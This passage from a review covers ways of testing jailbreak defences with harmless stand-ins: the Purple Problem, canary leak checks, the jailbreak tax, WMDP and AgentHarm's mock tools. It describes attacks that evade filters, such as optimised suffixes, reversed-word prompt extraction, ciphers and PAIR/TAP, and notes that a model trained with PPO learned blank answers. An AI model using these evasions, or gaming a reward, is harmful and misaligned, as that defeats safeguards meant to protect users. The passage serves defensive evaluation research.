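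False alarms seem to have been rare. Gakh and Bahsi also tested a combination of detectors in which this check could raise the alarm by itself, and the combination flagged only 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. But more than a quarter of the leak prompts went undetected. The improved check also depends on the model following an instruction during an attack that may include a command to ignore its instructions.

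A test in the style of the EICAR file would probably not have revealed the original fault. If a developer had given Vigil a response containing the secret, Vigil would presumably have flagged it, because nothing suggests that its search was broken, but the secret never appeared in the responses. The overall results would also have hidden the fault, because Vigil detected 83.8% of the leak prompts with no false alarms even though its canary check contributed nothing.

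Attackers can also evade the search deliberately. Gakh and Bahsi describe an earlier attack that asked for the instructions in an altered form, for example with the words in reverse order, and then restored the original. If the secret is altered too, a search for its exact text can miss the leak. Comparing each response with the full instructions would catch leaks that omit the secret, but this takes more computing, and altered text can defeat it too. If no alarm is raised, that is therefore only weak evidence that the instructions stayed private.

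The study used early versions of both tools, and its detection rates apply to one old model. When Gakh and Bahsi tried the same 11,000 prompts on two newer models from 2024, about 2% leaked the instructions from GPT-4o and 19% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models may also treat a planted secret differently. Developers who rely on such a check need to test it on the model they use, with prompts that leak its instructions.

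### Contests with a harmless prize

Some public contests use a secret or a fixed phrase as the target. In Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Players of Tensor Trust write instructions to protect a virtual bank account and try to break into other players' accounts. In the HackAPrompt competition, entrants had to make a model print a set phrase. Software can find the winners by searching responses for the password or phrase, so organisers can invite the public to attack a model without asking anyone to write a harmful request.

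However, the winning prompts may not be harmless, because their wording might also work with a harmful request. Publishing a collection of entries therefore carries the same risks as publishing any other attack corpus. Succeeding in a contest can also be easier than carrying out a real jailbreak. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests but have no reason to train them not to print a harmless phrase, so the contest's own instructions and filters are often the only defence.

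### Why these tests can't measure recognition of harm

A system can pass a test that uses a test string or a planted secret without being able to tell harmful text from harmless text. Even a system that never reveals its secret may answer a harmful request in full, because a jailbreak doesn't need to expose the system's instructions.

Antivirus testers tried to get past this limit with imitations of malware. One was a virus simulator that Doren Rosenthal sold for many years, on the assumption that a product able to detect a virus should also detect a simulation of it. AMTSO calls this assumption false. Different products recognise the same virus by different features, and there is no reason for them to flag harmless fragments. Some testers used the simulator to compare products anyway, and antivirus companies had to add detection for its files to avoid lower scores.

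Spycar, a later set of programs, was a more realistic test than the EICAR file. It carried out actions typical of spyware without doing damage, so a scanner could in principle recognise the behaviour. Its creators compared the EICAR file to the test button on a smoke detector and Spycar to a harmless imitation of a fire. But antivirus companies wrote detections for the Spycar files themselves, so a good result no longer showed that a product recognised the behaviour. A product that ignored Spycar might still have stopped real spyware by other means.

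Developers of jailbreak defences could do the same with any fixed, public substitute for a harmful request by making a filter react to that one item. Kim and colleagues' ban on the word "purple" is harder to satisfy this way because the tester can keep searching for new inputs that make the model use the word.

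## Attacking a ban on a harmless word

A model may give a harmful answer because its developer never properly described what it must not say, or because the defence didn't stop it from saying it. Most jailbreak tests don't distinguish between these causes. Kim and colleagues separated them with the Purple Problem, in which an output is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple", with or without a capital P. A text search can check this without error, and the test needs no harmful requests or outputs.

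### Definition and enforcement

A defence succeeds when the system's response L(x) lies outside D\*, the true set of unsafe outputs. For real harms, nobody can write down D\* in full, so developers approximate it with written rules, labelled examples or a trained classifier. Kim and colleagues call this approximation D̂. The defence is meant to keep the model from producing anything in D̂.

An output in D\* but not in D̂ is harmful but not covered by the developer's description, which is a failure of definition. An output in D̂ that still reaches the user is a failure of enforcement. An ordinary attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. In the Purple Problem D̂ equals D\*, so every failure is one of enforcement.

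The notation assumes that every output is either safe or unsafe, and that which one it is doesn't depend on the prompt. Both assumptions hold when the rule is a ban on a word, but they fit real harm less well, since the same account of how a scam works can help a victim or a fraudster.

### Models and questions

Kim and colleagues used three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each: an instruction-tuned version of the first Llama (Llama-IT), Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. All three were small even in 2024, and their scores are not direct evidence about today's models.

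GPT-3.5 wrote 3,552 questions on 17 topics, including food, sport and fairy tales. The team used 2,841 for training, 426 for choosing settings and 285 for the final test. The questions contain the word "purple" because such questions led models to use the word more reliably than questions about purple things. Llama-IT used it in over 80% of its answers when the question contained the word, but in only half when the question just hinted at the colour. Without a defence, the three models avoided the word in their answers to 10.9% to 15.1% of the test questions.

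The team assumed that the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's weights. They justified this generous assumption by noting that attacks built on one model often work on others. They were also generous to the defences, because they didn't require a defended model to remain useful and discarded only models that had obviously broken down, for example by producing gibberish.

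### Fine-tuning and adversarial training

The main defence was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In each pair, only the rejected answer contained the word "purple". When asked what red and blue make, the trained Llama-IT described a colour between the two.

The team attacked the models using the automated search introduced with AdvBench, which looks for a suffix, a string of characters to add to the end of a question. The team then retrained the models on questions with such suffixes, which is called adversarial training, and tested them on suffixes that were not in the training data. Finally, the team ran the search again on the retrained models.

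| Defence and test | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, ordinary questions | 11.6% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, optimised suffixes | at most 3.5% | at most 3.5% | at most 3.5% |
| Adversarially trained, unseen suffixes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained, suffixes optimised against it | 8.7% | 0% | 7.7% |

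The figures are defence success rates. The suffixes in the fourth row were new to the model, but they came from a search against an earlier version of it. A tester who stopped at that row would have reported a perfect defence.

The low figure for Llama-2-chat needs a qualification, because the attack succeeded only when the team removed the model's chat template during the search. This is the fixed text that normally surrounds each message and marks who is speaking. With the template in place, the team at best got the word in odd capitals, such as "PUrPLe", which the rule doesn't count. Someone running the model at home can remove the template, which a customer of a company's chatbot usually can't do.

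A tenth of the training data was enough for the defence to score 100% on ordinary questions. Larger training sets made the suffix search harder, but running it for longer still brought the defence success rate to zero. Against Llama-IT, the search succeeded with a 20-token suffix and 100 steps before any training, but needed 100 tokens and 500 steps after fine-tuning, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after adversarial training. Against Vicuna, however, the listed search took fewer steps after adversarial training, falling from 1,000 on average to 500.

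Training against one attack also made the models less robust to questions in French. The team translated the questions and checked the answers for "violet", the French word for purple. The fine-tuned models avoided it at least 98.2% of the time, but the adversarially trained ones did so only 68.1%, 24.6% and 73.3% of the time. The figure for the fine-tuned models somewhat overstates their robustness, because the team had used French questions to choose among training settings.

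They also tried an older training method, proximal policy optimisation, which rewards or penalises the model's own answers. The reward matched the ban exactly, giving 5 points to an answer without "purple" and 0 to one with it, but the resulting models were less robust. Some learned to return a blank answer, which satisfies the ban.

### Defences that screen or change the prompt

Some defences act on the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Kim and colleagues added three of these to the fine-tuned models. The first has another model paraphrase the prompt to try to destroy any suffix. The second puts four example refusals before the question. The third rejects prompts to which a language model assigns low probability, as it does to most optimised suffixes.

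| Defence added to the fine-tuned model | Success against existing suffixes | Success against an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 99.6–100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| Example refusals | 0% (Llama-IT), 100% (Vicuna), 1.8% (Llama-2-chat) | 0–6.7% |
| Rejecting improbable text | 100% | 0–24.2% |

The adapted attacks were simple. Those on paraphrasing and the improbability filter only required adding words around a suffix the team already had. Vicuna with example refusals resisted every existing suffix, but its resistance rate fell to 6.7% when the team repeated the search with the examples in place. Llama-2-chat with a standing instruction not to use the word showed a similar drop, from 86.3% to 0.7%.

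Kim and colleagues argue that an attacker can always exploit the gap between a rule about inputs and the actual definition, which concerns outputs. An improbable prompt is a sign of one kind of attack, but the developer wants to prevent certain outputs. The experiments support this argument for the defences tested, but three examples can't show that it always holds or rule out a better input filter.

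### Why an output filter solves the problem

A filter on the output has no such gap. The filtered system F(x) returns L(x) if L(x) is outside D̂, and a fixed refusal otherwise. If the refusal is harmless, F can fail only when the model produces something in D\* that D̂ misses. In the Purple Problem there is no such output, so the defence success rate is 100% against every attack. *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, called filtering "perfectly robust" for this reason.

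The result follows from the definition, so it isn't evidence that filters work on real harms. Dangerous instructions can be reworded, translated or written as computer code, and no list of strings covers every version. Even the ban on "purple" would fail if it were meant to stop the model naming the colour, because "PUrPLe" and "violet" would both pass the search.

The later version of the paper uses a trained classifier as the definition. DecodingTrust, a benchmark for several kinds of harmful output, scores toxicity with Perspective API, an automated text-rating service. Kim and colleagues used the same service as a filter and replaced every answer it flagged with a refusal. Measured toxicity fell to zero on all five models, from initial rates between 32.0% and 92.1%, and their scores on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, didn't change.

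That zero is circular because the filter and the judge use the same definition, so toxic text that the service fails to detect passes the filter and then counts as safe. A developer could do the same with almost any benchmark whose judge is public. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks test how well a definition is enforced without testing the definition itself, and that better definitions would improve both defences and tests.

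A poor definition also blocks harmless answers. When the team used HarmBench's classifier as the filter, it blocked 64.3% of Llama-2-chat's answers on SQuAD, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. The blocked answers included a quarterback's best rating and the places where the Huguenots first fled.

A filter that needs the complete answer also prevents users from reading along as the model writes, and generating a replacement answer takes more computing. Kim and colleagues suggest training the model too, so that the filter has to intervene less often.

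Because a text search can filter out a banned word perfectly, banning a word is useful for comparing defences that act before the output but almost useless for comparing filters. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking with the Purple Problem*, a workshop version of the paper, therefore offers the ban as a testbed for enforcement. To test filters without harmful material, testers need a rule that forbids something a text search can't find, such as a harmless subject that researchers have trained a model to refuse.

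### Other harmless rules

*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this kind before the Purple Problem. It has 14 scenarios with 19 rules, drawn from computer security and children's games. For example, one rule forbids the model from repeating a secret key. A few lines of code check each answer.

Optimised suffixes worked here too. On rules that forbid something, they cut the share of direct requests that Vicuna handled correctly from 69.6% to 17.0%, and Llama-2-chat's share from 38.5% to 14.1%. The official chat versions of Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, which their developers had trained to avoid harmful output, followed the rules worse than versions of the same models without that training. A low score on a harmless rule may therefore reflect weak rule-following in general.

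Ten of the 19 rules require the model to say something, and an output filter can't enforce those by refusing. Mu and colleagues had one model write 32 answers to each message and used the exact checker to choose the best. This raised the model's score by about 3.3 points out of 10 but took 32 times as much computation.

Models sometimes break a ban on a word even when nobody is attacking. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) told Llama-2 to complete factual statements but forbade one word. Forbidding the correct answer cut the odds of the model giving it more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong answer. The instruction therefore had a strong effect, but it isn't reliable. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used 2,500 prompts that call for a single word and measured how likely the model was to produce that word before any ban. The model broke the ban 5% of the time when that likelihood was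 low and 44% when it was high.

*Don't Say It!* (2026) had recent open-weight models play Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without using certain other obvious words. With no ban, between 24.7% and 34.0% of descriptions happened to avoid the forbidden words, depending on the model. When the prompt listed the forbidden words, compliance rose to 91.2% for Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and 97.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with reasoning.

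The study also blocked the forbidden words while the model was writing, a form of output control that should guarantee compliance. Gemma complied up to 98.5% of the time, but gpt-oss-20b did slightly worse than with the plain instruction, at 92.3% or 87.1% depending on the method. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the word the model was supposed to describe.

### Giving the model more time to reason

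Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can vary how much computing the models use for this. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning made two early OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They draw nearly the same distinction as Kim and colleagues, but call the two parts specification and compliance, and compare them to a law and the judges who apply it.

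The experiments mostly used harmless targets to isolate compliance. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. In another task, a web page contained hidden instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". The automated judge's verdicts matched human judgements on every result in the web task.

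For a given amount of attacker effort, success on these tasks usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though nobody had trained them against the particular attacks. There were exceptions, and an attacker with unrestricted control over the model's internal representation of part of the prompt succeeded almost every time. People who download an open-weight model have that kind of access, unlike OpenAI's customers.

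By contrast, however long the model reasoned, an automated attacker needed only a few attempts to obtain answers to requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of real misuse. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to how success was defined. The attacker would remove the bad intention from a request and ask for related general information, which the model's policy allowed but the benchmark's judge counted as a success. Human graders often disagreed about such answers.

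The explanation is plausible, though it comes from the models' developer and is based on reading samples. Extra reasoning still helps on real requests, despite their ambiguity. Longer reasoning considerably improved the models' scores against a fixed set of 35 published jailbreaks. When 40 people attacked o1-preview directly, they needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between.

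### Banned words on a newer model

OpenAI ran the closest thing to a repeat of the Purple Problem on a newer model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to obey the instructions with the highest authority when instructions conflict. The system's owner ranks above the application's developer, who ranks above the user. In a typical task, the owner's instructions ban certain words, protect a four-digit PIN or require a set format, and the attacker writes a user message meant to break the rule. A short program checks the model's answer.

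The team left real jailbreaks out of the training tasks because no program can grade them objectively. The team had also seen language models make mistakes when grading even simple rules. In one example, the owner required answers in JSON, a data format, and the attacker asked for plain text. The model answered in JSON, as required, but an automated judge still declared the attacker the winner.

Exact rules also have to be checked carefully. In the paper's sample conversation, the model has to define "pixel" although the word is banned. It writes "picture element" almost throughout but uses "pixels" in one sentence. A whole-word search for "pixel" would miss the plural, which a string search would catch.

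Kim and colleagues trained on a fixed set of suffixes. Guo and colleagues instead had a language model without safeguards write new attacks throughout training, test them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revise them based on the program's verdict. They also included harmless requests that only looked forbidden, and penalised the model for refusing them. Without these requests, resistance to attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for not refusing acceptable requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

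They then paid 127 people to attack three versions of the system. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of system and type of task, and those who succeeded shared it. The third version added a monitor, a second copy of the trained model that checked each answer against the rules.

| System | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
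| After training | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The monitor makes this a more realistic test of layered defences than one using the perfect filter for "purple". The team used an exact check for grading, but the monitor had to judge the answers without it, as a filter for real harms must.

These rates aren't comparable with those of the Purple Problem, because the attackers here wrote messages by hand, while Kim and colleagues ran an automated search with access to the model's weights. The table also lists 265 to 271 tasks per system, but there were only 19 types, so a task seems to be one person's work on one type. The share of types that at least one person broke is probably much higher than 11.7%.

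Testing with stored attacks would have made the original model look more resistant. Before the new training, GPT-5-Mini protected the password in 98% to 99% of prompts adapted from the Gandalf game. Guo and colleagues also report safer answers to real harmful requests after training, but this does not establish whether results on harmless rules transfer in general.

On stored tests, adding a monitor or similar safeguards to the trained model brought little benefit and sometimes made it less useful. The monitor helped more against an attacker that could learn. The team took a version of GPT-5 without safeguards and trained it to break the defended model's rules, rewarding each violation that the checking program confirmed. The attacker's success rate started low and rose during training with or without the monitor, but it rose considerably more slowly with the monitor.

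## Harmless questions with known answers, and mock tools for agents

An attacker can win the Purple Problem by getting a model to output one banned word, but someone misusing a model needs a correct answer, and an attack that gets past the safeguards may leave the model unable to give one. Real harmful requests are a poor way to measure this effect, because judging the answers takes an expert, and even an expert can't tell how much the attack degraded them without seeing the same model's answers with no safeguards.

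In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both difficulties by using mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse the questions, attacked the models and graded the answers. They then compared the results with those of the original model, which had no reason to refuse. They call the share of accuracy lost under attack the jailbreak tax.

### Three ways to forbid a harmless topic

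The quickest method is to add a line to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) telling the model, for example, to give no information about biology. This requires only the ability to write a system prompt, so it works on many commercial models as well as open-weight ones.

Fine-tuning is more like real safety training. The team trained two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models on questions paired with refusals, using 8,790 examples for mathematics and 9,998 for biology. To check whether this had damaged the models more generally, the team also tested the smaller one on other subjects. The version trained to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions, compared with 83.6% before training. The version trained to refuse biology scored 87.0% on easy competition mathematics, compared with 88.5% before.

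Both methods give the model an artificial rule. The third method, a set of questions called EvilMath, relies on the model's existing refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o reworded school mathematics problems to mention something alarming while keeping the numbers and logic the same. In the paper's simplest example, "1 + 1" becomes a sum about bombs. If the target model still answered, GPT-4o tried another alarming topic, up to five times.

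Rewording can also change a problem's meaning or make it so odd that the model can't follow it. The team therefore had GPT-4o reword the problems again with unicorns, potions and rare gemstones to make a control set called UnicornMath. A question stayed in EvilMath only if the target model solved its UnicornMath version.

The control was necessary because, without it, a tester would have blamed the jailbreak for many errors that the rewording had caused. The largest Llama model solved 95.1% of the original school problems but only 52.0% of the UnicornMath ones, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 56.5% of its UnicornMath set. These figures presumably describe the questions before filtering, since a model should score near 100% on questions it has already solved.

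Before attacking, the team measured how often each model refused the mathematics questions.

| Model | System prompt | Fine-tuning | EvilMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 69.5% | 95.1% | – |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 99.6% | 95.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 78.3% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | – | 92.8% |

The middle-sized model followed the system prompt almost perfectly, but the smallest failed to follow it on nearly a third of the questions, so attacks on that model start from a high baseline.

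### Calculating the tax

The main tests used 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP and 1,000 school mathematics word problems from GSM8K. Some experiments also used MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5.

Nikolić and colleagues define four quantities using p for a question, y for its correct answer, f for the model that has learned to refuse, A(f, p) for that model's response under attack, and ⊥ for a refusal.

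- **JailSucc** = Pr[A(f, p) ≠ ⊥] is the share of questions that the attacked model answers at all.
- **JailUtil** = Pr[A(f, p) = y | A(f, p) ≠ ⊥] is the share of those answers that are correct.
- **BaseUtil** = Pr[f_base(p) = y] is the accuracy of the original model, f_base, which doesn't refuse.
- **JTax** = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys.

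The paper's text and its first equation define a successful jailbreak differently. In the text, a jailbreak succeeds when the model gives the correct answer in the required format, while the equation counts any response other than a refusal. Only the equation is consistent with the results. Under the text's definition, every successful answer would be correct, so JailUtil would always be 100% and the tax could never be above zero.

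In a hypothetical example, the original model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, so BaseUtil is 90%. A tester trains it to refuse and then tries two attacks.

| | Questions answered | Correct answers | JailSucc | JailUtil | JTax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 800 | 720 | 80% | 90% | 0% |
| Attack B | 950 | 380 | 95% | 40% | 56% |

Attack B looks stronger if the tester counts only refusals, but attack A gives the misuser nearly twice as many correct answers.

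The tax has to be read together with the success rate, because an attack that works on only five questions in 1,000 can still have a tax of zero. The tax can also be misleadingly low if an attack works mainly on easy questions, because BaseUtil covers all the questions and JailUtil covers only those the model answered.

Taxes also aren't comparable across different kinds of question. A model that guesses on the four-option biology questions is right 25% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter Llama originally scored 79.2% on them, so an attack that reduced it to guessing would have a tax of about 68%. On word problems, a guess is almost always wrong, so the tax can approach 100%.

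### What eight kinds of attack cost

Two attacks served as baselines. One adds a line to the system prompt that cancels the ban, and the other fine-tunes the model again to undo the refusals. A third attack fills the prompt with up to 200 examples of a model answering forbidden questions. Two more are automated searches, and another translates the question into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. In the last two, PAIR and TAP, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies.

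PAIR cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on school mathematics by 91% (the abstract gives 92%) when the ban was in the system prompt. Cancelling the ban in the system prompt did not reduce accuracy, and the fine-tuning and many-example attacks reduced it only slightly. The ban had therefore not removed the model's knowledge, and the large losses came from the attacks.

An attack's success rate did not predict its jailbreak tax, the loss of accuracy in the answers it obtained. The many-example attack worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions, but those answers were about as accurate as the original model's. Some attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes.

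PAIR may do so badly because rewriting a question can remove information needed to solve it. To limit this, the team told the rewriting model in TAP, and in one version of PAIR, to change only the text around the question. TAP still reduced accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40%, so lost information is probably not the whole explanation, unless the rewriting model changed the questions anyway.

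The jailbreak tax didn't consistently rise with problem difficulty. PAIR reduced accuracy by over 80% on level 5 of the competition set, but both PAIR and TAP reduced it most on school mathematics, the easiest set.

On EvilMath, PAIR and TAP got an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%. One question compares two workers' earnings, measured in kilograms of cargo. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms in the UnicornMath version. After an attack on the EvilMath version, it explained its steps in detail but applied the pay rises to the wrong shipments and answered 7. A judge that checks only for refusals would have counted this wrong answer as a completely successful attack.

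The maximum tax is lower here than in the Llama tests, but the model, the type of refusal and the baseline all changed at once, so the difference can't be attributed to real safety training.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested whether larger models lose less accuracy under attack. Most attacks caused a similarly large loss on all three sizes of Llama 3.1. On the largest model, the attacks that succeeded most often on biology questions also tended to reduce accuracy the most.

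### Newer models lose less

A larger study of newer models found the opposite. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. On average, the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and by 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues took questions from five published multiple-choice science tests, wrapped them in each jailbreak and measured the drop in accuracy. Unlike the earlier team, they didn't train the models to refuse the questions. The drop shows the damage an attack does but not whether it gets past a safeguard. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would.

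| Test | Haiku 4.5, no attack | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, no attack | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology, text only) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA work) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

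The jailbroken scores are averages over all 28 attacks, and the Opus figures are for maximum reasoning. Most of the remaining loss for Opus comes from CloningScenarios. Its average loss on the other four tests works out at about 3.5%.

The two studies used different attacks, which may explain why their findings about capability differ. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 hide the question in a cipher, so the model has to decode it before answering. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and accuracy rose with decoding success. With PAIR, even a more capable model can't work out the answer if the rewriting has removed a number it needs. The Llama models were also all from one generation and far weaker than Opus 4.6. Each study covers only one developer's models, so neither shows how the tax changes with capability in general.

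An attack found by automated search against Anthropic's own filters was among those that reduced accuracy least on most of the models. It adds text before the question and leaves the question unchanged. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. In a separate check with 25 harmful biology prompts, 92% to 100% of the exchanges using this attack got past the deployed filter, depending on the model. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past it.

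Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbroken answers being poor when they argue that their models are safe. All of them work at Anthropic, but the finding is unflattering to the company's filters, so bias in its favour is less of a worry. They assume that an attack degrades harmful answers about as much as harmless ones, which they list as a limitation.

The loss may also depend on the type of question. Averaged over all models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering helps a great deal, and 12.0% on the WMDP questions, where it hardly helps. This is suggestive at best, because there were only five tests and they also differ in subject and length. If the pattern holds, tests of recall will understate how much jailbreaks damage a model's abilities on longer work.

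The five tests also involve no practical laboratory work. A model could answer every question about a laboratory procedure correctly and still be of little use to a beginner trying to carry it out. Measuring how much the model helps would take an experiment in which people attempt harmless laboratory work with and without it.

### WMDP and questions near dangerous knowledge

School mathematics has nothing to do with weapons, so testing what a jailbroken model could tell a misuser requires questions closer to the real subject. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) because AI developers kept their own tests of dangerous knowledge private, which made it hard for others to study how to remove that knowledge.

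A public list of dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so the team asked about related knowledge instead. Some questions test precursors, which a person would have to learn before the dangerous material. Others test facts in a sensitive field that are just short of dangerous, or components, such as one part of a cyberweapon. A model that doesn't know these things probably doesn't know the more dangerous ones either.

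Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one for quality. The team immediately removed any question that an expert considered sensitive. Two further experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

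The WMDP paper lists 4,157 questions, with 2,225 on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which uses the set for a different purpose, reports 3,668 questions in the public release. Studies that report WMDP scores may therefore not all have used the same questions.

During screening, the team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then used them to test the proxy. Two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team trained them to forget the public material. This is good evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for knowledge, although it comes from two old models and one subject.

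Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put the facts together in the right order.

The set was meant for testing unlearning, a defence that removes knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. If unlearning works, the model can't supply that knowledge even when a jailbreak stops it from refusing. The team's method, CUT, reduced Yi-34B's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. However, when the team applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, it also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which honest users need.

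The team also attacked Yi-34B, using one slightly modified question from each of the two subjects. The automated search got the answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. CUT also doesn't stop people who have downloaded a model from teaching it the material again.

WMDP alone can't test refusals because models often answer its questions, so Nikolić and colleagues first had to forbid models from answering biology questions. Without that step, a high score under attack may show only that the model knows some biology.

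### Mock tools

An agent is a language model that can use software tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. A jailbroken agent may make a payment or message a victim, so a tester can't let it use real tools.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around 104 mock tools. Each is a small program that returns prepared results and has no effect outside the test. For example, the mock search engine checks the query for an expected word and returns invented addresses, and the mock email tool reports that a message was sent but sends nothing. If the agent makes up a file name, the tool reports that no such file exists, so the agent can correct itself.

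An earlier benchmark, ToolEmu, used a language model to generate the tools' replies. Fixed programs are easier to check and give every agent the same reply to the same action. But an agent that tries a sensible approach the programs' designers didn't plan for may get an empty result and a lower score than it deserves.

AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task requires two to eight tools, usually in a particular order. Every task also has a second version with some details left out, and both versions come with and without a hint about the first tool, making 440 tasks in total.

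AgentHarm uses mock tools to avoid the real consequences of an attack, but its requests are openly malicious. Some of the agent's output could be harmful too. One scoring check is whether a phishing email is plausible and personal, and an email that passes would presumably work outside the test. Testers should therefore store the agents' transcripts as carefully as other harmful outputs.

A program does most of the scoring and gives partial credit. It checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the right order and, for example, wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic, and separately checks for refusals.

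Every harmful task has a benign counterpart on the same subject. In the counterpart to a task about forged documents, the agent has to find the UK's consular website and report a lost passport by email. The benign tasks measure how well the agent works when it has no reason to refuse, much as BaseUtil does in the jailbreak tax.

The team attacked models from 2024 with a single published template, adapted for agents.

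| | Harm score, no attack | Harm score, template | Score on tasks not refused, template | Score on benign tasks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 81.9% | 82% |

Once the agents stopped refusing, they did the harmful tasks nearly as well as the benign ones. Applying the jailbreak tax formula to the last two columns gives about 6% for GPT-4o and almost nothing for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks aren't identical. Some models rarely refused even without an attack. Mistral Large 2, for example, refused 1.1% of the harmful requests and scored 82.2%.

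Zhu and colleagues found a much larger loss in a preliminary test of agents on open-ended biology tasks. A version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training scored 58.6% with no attack. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40.0% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the written tests. The AgentHarm tasks are short and fairly easy, which may explain part of the difference. Five of the nine attacks also required the agent to work in a cipher throughout, and it kept reverting to plain text. A more skilled attacker might lose less.

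Andriushchenko and colleagues kept 30% of the 440 tasks private because public tasks could end up in training data. Of the remaining tasks, 264 form the public test and 44 are for adjusting settings. The team has never sent the private tasks to a developer's public service. It runs them on its own copies of commercial models, hosted on Microsoft's Azure, which doesn't pass the inputs on to the developers. A model that did much better on the public tasks than on the private ones would probably have been trained on the public ones. The team thinks memorising them would bring little benefit anyway, because the score depends on a series of actions rather than a single answer.

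Mock tools make the tasks easier and less realistic, as the team acknowledges. The user sends only one message, always in English. The test doesn't work for agents built around other tools, because the scoring depends on the mock ones. A high score shows that an agent is willing to attempt a crime and can follow the basic steps, but not that it would succeed against real banks, websites or victims.

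### Isolating a simulated target

A mock email tool can't reach anyone. Tests of hacking ability are riskier, because the model needs working software and a network to attack, and it may be able to reach anything connected to that network.

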